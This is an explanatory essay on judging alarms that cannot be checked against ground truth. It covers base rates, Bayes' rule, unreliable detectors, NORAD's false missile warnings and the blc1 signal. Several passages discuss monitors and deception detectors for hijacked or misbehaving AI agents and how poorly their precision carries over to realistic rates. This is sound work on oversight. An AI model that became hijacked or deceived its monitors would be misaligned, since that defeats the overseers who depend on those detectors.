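# How to judge alarms that cannot be corroborated against ground truth

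## What an alarm claims and why some cannot be checked

An alarm is a signal from a safety system that reports a specific danger, such as gas in a bedroom, a missile in flight or an intruder on a computer network. Most alarms are easy to judge because somebody can go and look. When a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast, the person at the toaster knows why. But sometimes the people who receive an alarm cannot look, and they still have to decide what to believe and act on it. Missile-warning officers, pipeline controllers, pilots and physicians have long had to do this, and people who supervise AI systems with automated monitors now have a similar job.

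A person woken by a carbon monoxide alarm cannot confirm it by sight or smell, because the gas has no colour and no odour. How the person feels proves little, because manufacturers set the alarms to sound before symptoms begin, and moderate poisoning resembles flu. Investigating would also mean staying in the house, which official guidance advises against. *Responding to Residential Carbon Monoxide Incidents* (2002), a US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) guide for fire crews, tells dispatchers to send callers outdoors immediately, without stopping to air the house unless someone is unconscious or cannot leave. Boulder County's *Carbon Monoxide* page tells residents not to try to find the source.

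*Ground truth* means the facts that an alarm is about, as someone could establish them without relying on the alarm. In this house, it is how much carbon monoxide was in the bedroom when the alarm went off. *Corroboration* is evidence for the same danger from a source that could have disagreed. The fire crew's own meter can corroborate the alarm, but a neighbour who heard it through the wall cannot, because he would have heard it with or without gas in the room. A *spurious source* is anything other than the reported danger that sets off the alarm, such as a fault, a test signal or a harmless event. A *false positive* is an alarm that sounds when the danger is absent. Leer, in *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Activations*, an article for firefighters, notes that the sensors in most current home alarms can also react to other gases and vapours, which is why the product standard tests them against butane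 and isopropyl alcohol.

Sometimes the crew arrives, measures normal air and finds no faulty appliance. CPSC acknowledges such cases and credits a 1998 change in standards with making them rarer. The alarm may still have been real, because exhaust can blow back down a flue for a while and then clear. The crew would later measure normal air whether that happened or the sensor was faulty. An alarm that nobody has shown to be either real or spurious is an *unresolved alarm*, and the crew does not know enough to record it as a false positive.

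### Three questions inside every alarm

Calling an alarm true or false combines three questions: did the sensor respond to something outside itself, was that thing the danger the alarm names, and does that danger, if present, call for action? The answers often differ, so answering one question does not necessarily settle the others.

On 4 December 2025, phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert came from ShakeAlert, an early-warning system operated by the US Geological Survey (USGS). USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces it to five seismic stations. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres were malfunctioning, and a fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer. The signals from these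 four stations were unrelated to ground motion. The fifth station, in a built-up area, picked up a real disturbance, but it was local noise. Confirming that the fifth station's instrument worked would therefore not have shown whether an earthquake had occurred.

The episode also had a *shared cause of error*, a fault or condition that can mislead two detectors at once. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) reports that ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it issues an alert. The communications trouble alone accounted for three sensors.

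In December 1994, Chicago's fire department answered about 3,500 carbon monoxide alarms in 48 hours, Leer recounts, and three people went to hospital with possible poisoning. The instruments seem to have worked. A temperature inversion, in which warm air sits on top of colder air and holds it down, had trapped vehicle exhaust near the ground. Most of the alarms were correct if an alarm means that there is carbon monoxide in the air, but false positives if it means that the concentration threatens the people in the house. Counting false positives therefore requires a definition of the danger. The present standard defines it partly by keeping alarms silent at or below 30 parts per million, a level unlikely to harm a healthy adult.

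Border officers who screen lorries for radioactive material have official names for these distinctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls an alarm *false* if no nuclear or radioactive material set it off, and *innocent* if the material that set it off was permitted or exempt. Fertiliser, ceramics and building materials can all contain enough natural radioactivity to trigger a detector. Only an alarm that is neither false nor innocent calls for a security response. Both definitions include the words "found by subsequent assessment". This works for a lorry because an officer can hold it and scan it again. If the officer still cannot decide, the IAEA guidance prescribes expert help, but it includes no category for alarms that the experts cannot resolve either.

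An alarm system's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real, can depend heavily on whether an alarm has to call for action to count as real. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that network-monitoring software raised at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% of the alerts belonged to attacks that succeeded and at least 27% to attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched the kind of event its author had in mind but the event had a legitimate explanation. Precision for these alerts is at least 27% if "real" means that somebody was attacking, and about 0.01% if it means that somebody got in.

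Warnings about the future are harder to score. A hurricane warning reports a risk, and if the storm turns out to sea, that does not show there was no risk. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Brenda Mackie of University College London's Warning Research Centre compares such a warning to fire insurance, which nobody considers a mistake because the house didn't burn. Yet the same briefing note defines a false alarm as a warning of an event that does not occur, which would make the hurricane warning a false alarm. The insurance comparison seems right for a single warning. It does not excuse a forecaster whose predicted events never happen, though it takes a long record to tell that forecaster from an unlucky one.

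### Why the facts may be missing

Ground truth may come too late. ShakeAlert's staff checked the data and found the December alert false, but the cancellation went out several minutes after the alert (KION, 2025), when the shaking from a real earthquake would already have ended. In other cases the traces have gone, or nobody recorded them. For example, exhaust that blew back down a flue at three in the morning has left the house by four. Other alarms are about things that nobody can observe directly, such as intentions. A *deception detector* is meant to tell from an AI system's text or internal activity when the system is trying to create a false belief.

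Each of these situations puts the person judging the alarm in a different position. An answer that comes too late to inform the decision can still go on the record. The USGS can record the December alert as a false positive and know slightly more about its system. Such answers can take a long time and still be useful. Yang and colleagues found that analysts at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average to investigate a successful attack.

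Lost traces cannot be recorded afterwards, but better recording can help with the next alarm of the same kind if the record is independent of the alarm. Some home alarms store the peak concentration they measure, which is useful to a fire crew, but that number comes from the sensor whose reliability is in doubt. A separate logging meter in the hallway would provide an independent record. When an alarm is about a system's intentions, each additional log of what the system wrote or computed adds evidence, but somebody must still infer the intention from it, and that inference remains open to dispute however complete the log is.

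These situations overlap. At first, checking the carbon monoxide alarm would take too long, and an hour later there may be nothing left to check.

### The base-rate effect

Suppose an automated system watches a million cases, and the danger is real in ten of them. The *base rate*, meaning how common the danger is among all the cases watched, whether or not they set off an alarm, is then ten in a million. The system looks excellent on two other measures. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real dangers that set off the alarm (machine-learning researchers call it recall), is 99%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, is 0.1%.

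The system will catch about 10 real dangers. It will also go off in 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless cases, producing about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the chance that an alarm is real when nothing else is known about it, is therefore about 1%.

This happens even though the detector's alarm is strong evidence of danger. The alarm is 990 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, a figure called the *likelihood ratio*. But harmless cases outnumber real ones by almost 100,000 to one, so an alarm by itself is still probably false. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore this imbalance and read "99% sensitivity" as "99% of alarms are real".

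With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top line counts real alarms, and the bottom line counts all alarms. If the detector stays exactly as it is and only the number of real dangers changes, precision moves across almost its whole range:

| Real dangers in a million cases | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
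|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem for automated security alarms. Axelsson assumes a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. If the detector has perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the security officer sees two real alarms and one false one each day, so about 66% of alarms are real. Cutting the sensitivity to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 instead produces a hundred false alarms a day and lowers the share to about 2%.

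Axelsson concluded that intrusion detectors are limited much more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise attacks. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his scenario allows. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers write more logs and intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same pace. His numbers are open to dispute because they depend on what counts as a single case. He conceded that an intruder who works under a stolen identity for days would touch far more than ten records and give a detector more chances. That changes the threshold, but the same arithmetic still applies.

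The same arithmetic applies to detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as e-mail and web browsers. A *monitor* is an automated system, often a language model itself, that reviews an agent's activity and flags some of it. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were bad. Real hijackings are probably much rarer. One detector they trained ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one about 88 times in 100, but with 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one.

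A second example from the same month, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), has an even wider gap. Failures made up 87% of its test runs, so nearly every flag was correct, with precision around 0.97 to 0.99. By the paper's calculation, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

### Why precision is the figure that goes missing

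A person who receives an alarm wants to know its precision, which is the probability that the alarm is real. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe the detector, and engineers can measure both in a laboratory, where they know the ground truth because they create it. They release a known quantity of carbon monoxide beside a hundred detectors and count how many sound, then do the same with clean air.

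Precision has no such test. One way to find it is to count how many past alarms from the field were real, which requires ground truth about each of them. The other is to calculate it from the formula, which requires the base rate in the field, and therefore knowing how many real dangers there were, including those that set off no alarm. Neither method works where nobody can check. If the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate are also unknown, the formula has no reliable inputs.

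Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) observe in *Prevalence Determines Precision* that a detector's false positives cannot be told apart from its true ones using the detector alone, because it has accepted both as real. They found a rare setting where an outside record could expose the false ones. Their detector searched stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow scheduled economic announcements, and official calendars showed afterwards which detections were genuine. On the dates of the US central bank's meetings, where every candidate was a real announcement, none of the detections was false. On the first Fridays of the month, where 82% of candidates were real, 9% of detections were false. On a broad range of business days, where about 10% of candidates were real, 81.7% of detections were false. Averaging the precision (the share of detections that were genuine) from the first two sets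 would have given an estimate of 0.955 for the third, where the measured precision was 0.183.

With the right base rate, the formula predicted a precision of 0.177, so the detector's error rates carried over from one setting to the other here, even though its precision did not. Error rates will not always carry over. Abbasi and colleagues kept the share of hijacked sessions at 2% and varied only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks, and precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. A false-positive rate is an average over harmless cases, and those in the field may resemble attacks more often than those in the test.

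The base rate is still the larger gap. Axelsson called his own figures for it "subjective at present" and hoped later work would measure it. In 2026, Abbasi and colleagues still had no measured share of hijacked sessions for the formula, and reported results for assumed shares from 1% to 10%.

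## How far one alarm should change belief

How far an alarm should change somebody's mind depends on how probable the danger was beforehand and on the alarm's likelihood ratio. *Bayes' rule*, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that the danger is real with the chance that it is not, so a danger with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. If a carbon monoxide alarm is 100 times as likely to sound with gas in the room as without it, hearing it raises those odds to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

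This form separates arguments about the danger from arguments about the detector, so two people who disagree about the result can find out which figure they disagree about. It also shows how strong the evidence has to be. If the odds of danger start at 1 to 999, the likelihood ratio must be above 999 to make the danger more likely than not.

### Where the odds before the alarm come from

The base rate for a case depends on its *reference class*, the group of cases it is counted with. The bedroom with the alarm belongs to the class of all bedrooms on all nights, the class of bedrooms above a gas boiler in winter, and perhaps the class of bedrooms above a boiler with an old flue. Suppose dangerous gas occurs on 1 night in 10,000 in the widest class, 1 in 1,000 in the middle one and 1 in 100 in the narrowest. The same alarm, with its likelihood ratio of 100, then gives a 1%, 9% or 50% probability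 of dangerous gas.

Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects more than the definition of probability as a frequency. He says the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief. Physicians face this problem with every patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies to a proposal that doctors should read medical probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual. He thinks this doesn't resolve the real difficulty, because the doctor must still decide which objective considerations count.

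A common compromise is to narrow the reference class by features that plausibly affect the danger, and to stop when too few cases remain to estimate a rate. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making many such predictions at once with statistical tools, and argue that the problem is milder at scale. This helps somewhat if a company handles thousands of alarms, but it doesn't help a householder with only one.

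The likelihood ratio has to come from the same class of cases as the base rate. During the Chicago inversion of 1994, trapped exhaust was setting off alarms across the city, so a false-positive rate from ordinary nights would have made each alarm look like much stronger evidence than it was.

Records often contain no example of the danger. Suppose that inspectors have checked 1,000 comparable cases and found every one harmless. If the base rate were set to zero, no alarm could ever raise it. *Laplace's rule of succession* gives a better figure. After *n* cases with the same outcome, the probability that the next one differs is 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1 in 1,002. The rule follows from a method in Thomas Bayes's 1763 essay, in which he assumed that every value of an unknown chance is equally likely before any observations.

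By the same method, after 1,000 harmless cases there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 270. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 900 would turn the point estimate of 1 in 1,002 into a 47% probability of danger, and the ends of the range into 2% and 77%. Averaging over the whole range, with each value weighted by its probability, also gives 47%, so the point estimate is enough for somebody who must give a single number. The range is better for a record or a handover because it shows how far that number could move if more cases came in, whereas 47% alone doesn't show whether it is based on a thousand cases or a million.

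Even the range depends on Bayes's starting assumption, which fits rare dangers poorly because it sets the chance of danger at one half when there are no records. An estimate from a narrow class with few cases therefore depends heavily on that assumption. It is worth calculating the answer for two or three defensible classes and reporting the spread.

### When the detector may be broken

So far the likelihood ratio has been a known property of the detector. Often the person judging the alarm is also unsure whether the detector works. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model this doubt for scientific instruments. With probability *r* the instrument is fully reliable, so that it gives a positive report when the thing it tests for is there and only then. Otherwise it is no better than a randomiser and gives a positive report with probability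 *a*, whatever the facts. In the simplest case, where the instrument tests directly for a danger of prior probability *h*, an alarm can come about in three ways:

- The danger is present and the detector is reliable, with probability *hr*.
- The danger is present and an unreliable detector happens to fire, with probability *h*(1 − *r*)*a*.
- The danger is absent and an unreliable detector happens to fire, with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*.

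Together these add up to *hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*, the total probability of an alarm. Dividing the cases with danger by that total gives

P(danger | alarm) = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

and dividing the cases with a reliable detector by it gives

P(reliable | alarm) = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

One alarm raises the probability of danger, provided there is some chance the detector works. It can also raise or lower trust in the detector. A reliable detector sounds as often as the danger occurs, with probability *h*, and an unreliable one sounds with probability *a*. If *h* is smaller than *a*, unreliable detectors sound more often than reliable ones, so hearing an alarm lowers trust.

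Take a danger with a prior probability of 0.001 and a detector that is 90% likely to be reliable. The result depends on how often the detector would fire if it were broken:

| *a*, chance that a broken detector fires | Likelihood ratio of the alarm | Danger after the alarm | Trust after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,001 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 901 | 47% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 2% | 2% |

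The two percentages nearly match in every row because the danger is so rare. If the danger is present, the alarm almost certainly came from a working detector, and if it is absent, the detector must be broken. When *a* is 0.01, a real danger and a broken detector are about equally likely explanations, but when *a* is 0.5, a broken detector is much more likely.

The danger and the initial trust in the detector are the same in these rows, so the verdict changes only because *a* does. Nobody can measure *a* without ground truth, because they would need to know which detectors were broken and which of their alarms were false. A quiet history helps only a little. A detector that has been silent for 1,000 nights was probably not broken and firing half the time, but a working detector would have been silent too, and a fault that began yesterday may behave differently.

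Choosing a conventional value does not help. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, follow Bovens and Hartmann in using 0.5 as a default. That may be reasonable for a stranger who answers yes or no to a question. It seems far too high for a smoke or gas detector, since people would soon remove a device that went off at random half the time. Using the default would lower the result in the example from 47% to 2%.

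The model also makes the questionable assumption that unreliable instruments behave randomly, which Claveau names as a limitation in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Real faults tend to last. If solvent vapour has contaminated a detector's sensor, it will probably keep sounding, so the householder learns almost nothing from a second alarm a minute later. Yet for the detector with *a* at 0.01, the model raises the probability of danger from 47% to about 99% after the second alarm, because a random device that fires one time in a hundred seldom fires twice in a row.

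A detector's reports alone may not show how reliable it is. Merdes and colleagues tested a version of this problem in simulation, giving agents ten reports about whether a claim was true, from a source of unknown reliability. Some agents revised their trust after every report, using either Bovens and Hartmann's model or one by Erik Olsson that allows for sources that are systematically wrong. Others kept their trust fixed at about two-thirds. When all the agents started with even odds on the claim, revising trust barely improved accuracy. Agents that began by mildly trusting a source that was always wrong could not discover this, because its reports were consistent with each other. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can establish a source's reliability without a record of how its past reports turned out.

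### Hume and the improbable report

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how to treat a report of an event that is less likely than an error by the source. In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Hume was attacking religious belief, but an officer whose screen shows an unexpected attack faces the same question.

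In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman (2000) uses Bayes' rule to argue mainly against Hume's claim that uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against a miracle. Earman takes this to mean that, after enough observations without an exception, the probability of an exception is zero. In the odds form of the rule, zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no number of witnesses or instruments could raise that probability. Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes's essay published, objected to Hume's claim in 1767. He wrote that if a solid lands on the same face a million times, the next throw will probably, but not certainly, land the same way. The rule of succession puts that probability at 1,000,001 in 1,000,002.

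Hume's own example is an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, though he allowed that very strong testimony should have persuaded him. Earman replies that a rule that turns uniform experience into certainty would require the prince never to believe in ice. Hume tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the prince had no experience of cold climates, so the reports did not strictly contradict what he knew. This amounts to saying that the prince used the wrong reference class. But, as Earman points out, the prince could not have known that temperature mattered until he had learned about ice.

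Earman makes almost the opposite complaint, that the maxim is an unhelpful tautology on the reading he prefers. On that reading, testimony makes a miracle credible only if the miracle is more probable than not given the testimony. Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel had proposed a more practical reading, which compares the probability of the event before any report with the probability that a false report of it would occur. For the detector with *a* at 0.5, the chance of a real danger is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 20, so the alarm is probably false. Earman accepts that a credible event must be more probable than a false report of it, but notes that this is not enough, since a witness might well have stayed silent about a real event.

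Hume has defenders. *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh, 2005) questions whether Hume's notion of probability is Bayesian. *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2013) contends that Earman misreads him, and *Hume, miracles, and probabilities* offers another probabilistic reading of the maxim. For judging alarms, what Hume meant matters less than the arithmetic, and his instinct about the arithmetic was sounder than some of his critics allowed. Price imagined a witness who is right ten times for every time he is wrong, and concluded that the odds are ten to one that any event the witness reports took place. But ten to one is the witness's precision over past reports, which does not carry over to much rarer events. If ten is instead the likelihood ratio, a report of a one-in-a-million event raises its probability to only about 1 in 100,000.

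Some improbable reports don't deserve this suspicion. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, points out that a witness loses no credibility when the event is improbable only because the report is so specific. Reppert gives the example of a newspaper that names a lottery winner. Taken literally, Hume's theory implies that readers should disbelieve the newspaper, since the winner's chance was smaller than the newspaper's error rate. But a mistaken newspaper could have named anyone. Suppose the newspaper is 90% likely to be reliable and otherwise picks one of a million tickets at random. Then *h* and *a* are both one in a million, so trust in the newspaper stays at 90%, and belief in the win is also about 90%.

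Specific detail makes an alarm more credible only if the alarm's errors are spread over many possible messages. A home carbon monoxide alarm has only one message, so every false alarm is identical to a real one. An earthquake alert names a place and a magnitude, but a fault in one region's communications will tend to produce false alerts for that region, so the detail adds no credibility.

A detector's alarms are less credible when it reports several unrelated rare dangers. McGrew's *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses Henry, a character invented by the philosopher Robert Fogelin, who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities. Fogelin uses Henry to argue that low prior probability alone can make testimony unbelievable, but McGrew attributes most of the effect to the number of independent stories. The detector model gives the same result. With *a* at 0.01, one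 alarm leaves the probability of the danger at 47%. If the same detector then reports a second danger, equally rare and unconnected to the first, the probability of each falls to about 8%, because a broken detector explains both alarms better than two rare events do.

### Can a low prior excuse dismissing every alarm?

Suppose a warning officer puts the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 901 raises it to only about 0.09%, so he dismisses the alarm. He will dismiss every equally strong alarm after it, including one set off by a real attack. Each dismissal follows from his prior, so simply telling him to respect the evidence won't help.

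One can fairly ask him where the one in a million came from. Experience alone would not justify a figure that low. Twenty years of daily watching without an attack is about 7,300 days, so the rule of succession puts the chance of an attack the next day at roughly 1 in 7,300. Starting from that figure, the same alarm raises the probability to about 11%. A figure of one in a million needs some further argument, perhaps about what the adversary wants or can do, and that argument may fail in exactly the circumstances that lead to an attack.

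He should also say, before the next alarm, what evidence would change his mind. The odds form tells him how strong it has to be: starting from one in a million, a likelihood ratio of about a million makes an attack as likely as not. He can then write down which observations would supply it, such as a detection by equipment that shares no parts or data with the detector that raised the alarm. (He may well want to act on a much lower probability, depending on what a mistake in either direction would cost.)

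The timing matters because *a* is easy to adjust afterwards. Somebody who does not want to believe an alarm can decide that the detector was always a bit erratic and raise *a* from 0.01 to 0.5, which lowers the probability of danger in the earlier example from 47% to 2% without any new evidence. Trust in the detector also falls to 2%. If the officer carries that figure over to the next alarm, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.04, so he will in effect ignore the detector even though nobody has inspected it. Somebody who badly wants to believe an alarm can cheat in the other direction by lowering *a*.

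Earman holds that any account of evidence must allow that evidence could in principle establish even a resurrection or the landing of a UFO, while still giving little credence to most actual reports of such things. The officer can meet both requirements by setting a low prior and stating how much evidence would change it. If he cannot name an observation that would be sufficient and that he could realistically obtain, the detector cannot alter his decisions, and the people who rely on him should know that before an alarm sounds.

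## Searching for a spurious source

Even when nobody can look at the danger, somebody can often look at the detector. If a technician opens a carbon monoxide alarm and finds solvent on the sensor, there is less need to guess how often a broken detector would fire. A search for a spurious source works best in this order:

1. Preserve the record. Save the readings, settings and logs before anyone resets the equipment, including data that seem to have nothing to do with the alarm.
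2. List the ordinary causes, such as faults, tests in progress, recent changes to the equipment and harmless events that resemble the danger.
3. From each cause, derive a prediction that a real danger would not share.
4. Test that prediction.
5. Try to reproduce the alarm on demand, by recreating the suspected cause at a time when the danger is certainly absent.
6. Check that the explanation covers every feature of the alarm, including its timing, its size and anything that should have happened but didn't.

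The third step is easy to skip because many checks seem like tests but can't distinguish between the two possibilities. If a householder opens a window and the alarm stops, the cause could equally be solvent vapour or carbon monoxide. Resetting the alarm outdoors is more useful, because a contaminated sensor should sound again in clean air, where gas in the bedroom can't set it off.

Physicists have the same problem when an instrument produces a surprising result. In *The Neglect of Experiment* (1986) and later work, Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, described how they argue that such a result is genuine. In what he calls the Sherlock Holmes strategy, which matches steps two to four, they eliminate every plausible source of error and every alternative explanation, then accept what remains. Scientists who reported electrical discharges in Saturn's rings argued this way,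 ruling out faulty telemetry, lightning and dust.

Another of Franklin's strategies is to check that the apparatus shows an artefact that ought to be there. If a chemist dissolves a sample before measuring its spectrum, the solvent's spectrum should appear as well. Step five is similar, because the investigator creates the suspected artefact and checks whether the alarm follows. Franklin also allows a result to be evidence of its own validity. Galileo's crude telescope might have produced spurious specks of light near Jupiter, but it would hardly have produced specks that moved and disappeared as orbiting moons would. In step six, the investigator likewise checks whether an explanation fits the details of what it explains.

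Franklin doesn't claim that any strategy, or any fixed combination of them, guarantees a correct result. The Sherlock Holmes strategy is the riskiest for judging alarms because it depends on a complete list of alternative explanations, and a hurried list will usually leave something out.

### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US and Canadian headquarters for missile warning, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, and at the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not aboard.

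Officials then looked at the raw data from the early-warning satellites, which showed no launches, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD recognised the error in only three minutes.

Explaining the false alarm took much longer. The false attack came from software NORAD was using to test its new computers, but nobody could work out exactly how the simulated data had reached the live displays. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported the following March that four months of investigation had not reproduced the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault.

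Forden and colleagues repeat the better-known version, in which somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If somebody loaded the wrong tape, operators need to be more careful, but if test data can enter a live system by an unknown route, the tests should run on a separate system. NORAD had already asked for a separate test system but didn't get the money. It installed one after the false alarm, at a cost of $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor.

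The false attacks of 1980 had a different cause. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described three of them to President Carter in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

| Date | Missiles shown on the displays | Duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 at Strategic Air Command; 9,000 at the alternate command centre | 6 seconds | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, then 2,020 at Strategic Air Command; 200, then 220 at the Pentagon | About half an hour | Bomber crews started their engines; an airborne command post took off in the Pacific |
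| 6 June | 2,000 at Strategic Air Command; 6 at the Pentagon; 2,020 at the alternate command centre | 17 minutes | Bomber crews started their engines |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, found that all the command posts recognised the data of 3 June as false within minutes. The officers had three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that an attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The lack of detections is evidence from a second source, which also mattered in the Soviet alarm of 1983. The other two reasons are predictions of the kind required in step three. A computer fault can easily show 200 missiles on one screen and none on another, but a real attack would look much the same on every screen.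 By the time the Pentagon's display reached 220 missiles, it indicated that all of them had landed.

The officers had judged the alarm false before anyone knew its cause. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. Investigators concluded that a failing component in the equipment that assembled the messages had changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

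That explanation fits nearly all the evidence. The sensors showed nothing because the fault was downstream of them, in the outgoing messages. The command posts disagreed because the 2s appeared in different places in different messages. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because their data arrived by another route. The figures of 6 and 9,000 in Brown's memo fit less well. Three 2s might add up to 6, but 9,000 is hard to get from zeros and 2s. Either the component sometimes failed in a different way, or somebody recorded or copied the number wrongly.

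According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping that the error would return. It did on 6 June, and because the system was live, bomber crews started their engines again. Brown's memo describes the same event as a recurrence that a new software safeguard had failed to stop. The two accounts are compatible, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written on 6 June, calls the new data "almost identical" to those of 3 June.

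The fault recurred, so it was probably in equipment that NORAD had been running on both days. The recurrence did not identify the faulty component, whereas switching a suspected cause on and off would have. By mid-June a task force had decided that a 46-cent chip was the most likely cause, but on 12 July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. Four analyses then ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as a factor. One of them, by Ford Aerospace, still concluded that the chip was at fault, but nobody seems to have established why it failed.

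NORAD could prevent a repeat without knowing why the component had failed. It changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers left at zero, and installed a display showing what it was sending to the other command posts. Those changes would also help if another component failed in the same way.

Better records might have helped earlier. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that equipment faults produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, but before June 1980 nobody had kept a record of these incidents. Memory is an unreliable substitute for records. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, is often said to have received a call at three in the morning about 2,200 incoming missiles, but accounts differ on the date. The National Security Archive gives 9 November 1979, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms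 Control Association, gives 3 June 1980.

### A signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

Astronomers who look for alien radio transmissions have to distinguish them from the many human ones. On 29 April 2019, the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded a signal near 982 MHz while pointing at Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun. Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signs of alien technology, named the signal blc1. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest account of the search for its source.

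The signal was less than 4 hertz wide, and no known natural process produces anything so narrow. Its frequency drifted slowly, as it would if the transmitter and the telescope were accelerating relative to each other. It lasted five hours, longer than the interference from aircraft and satellites that the project had seen before. Most importantly, it appeared only when the telescope was pointing at Proxima Centauri. The telescope was alternating between 30 minutes on the star and 5 minutes on other objects. Strong interference from the ground usually shows up wherever a telescope points, so the project's software discards signals that also appear in the observations of other objects.

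The team first checked that the equipment had worked normally. They then consulted the observatory and the Australian communications regulator, and found no known interference or registered transmitter at that frequency.

Next the team checked whether the other observations had been too insensitive to detect blc1. They were shorter and pointed mostly at quasars, which emit radio noise of their own, and the team calculated that these differences would weaken the signal by a factor of about 3. Blc1 averaged about 18 times the noise level, so it should still have been about 6 times the noise level, slightly above the team's limit of 5. Adding all nine observations together revealed nothing either. A faint trace in the last one had the wrong drift, and the team treated it as inconclusive. Either the source was in that part of the sky, or its brightness had happened to rise and fall in step with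 the telescope's schedule.

The team then compared the drift with the motion of vehicles, aircraft, satellites and space probes, and found no match. Anything on the ground or in the air that moved fast enough to cause the drift would have passed too quickly. Drifting electronics were harder to exclude, because a signal generator can produce any drift.

The alien explanation was almost as flexible. The drift did not match what the team expected from the Earth's motion relative to the star. But a transmitter on one of the star's planets could have produced a drift of roughly the right size, and a transmitter built to be noticed might have adjusted its frequency deliberately. The drift could not count against either explanation when both were stated so loosely.

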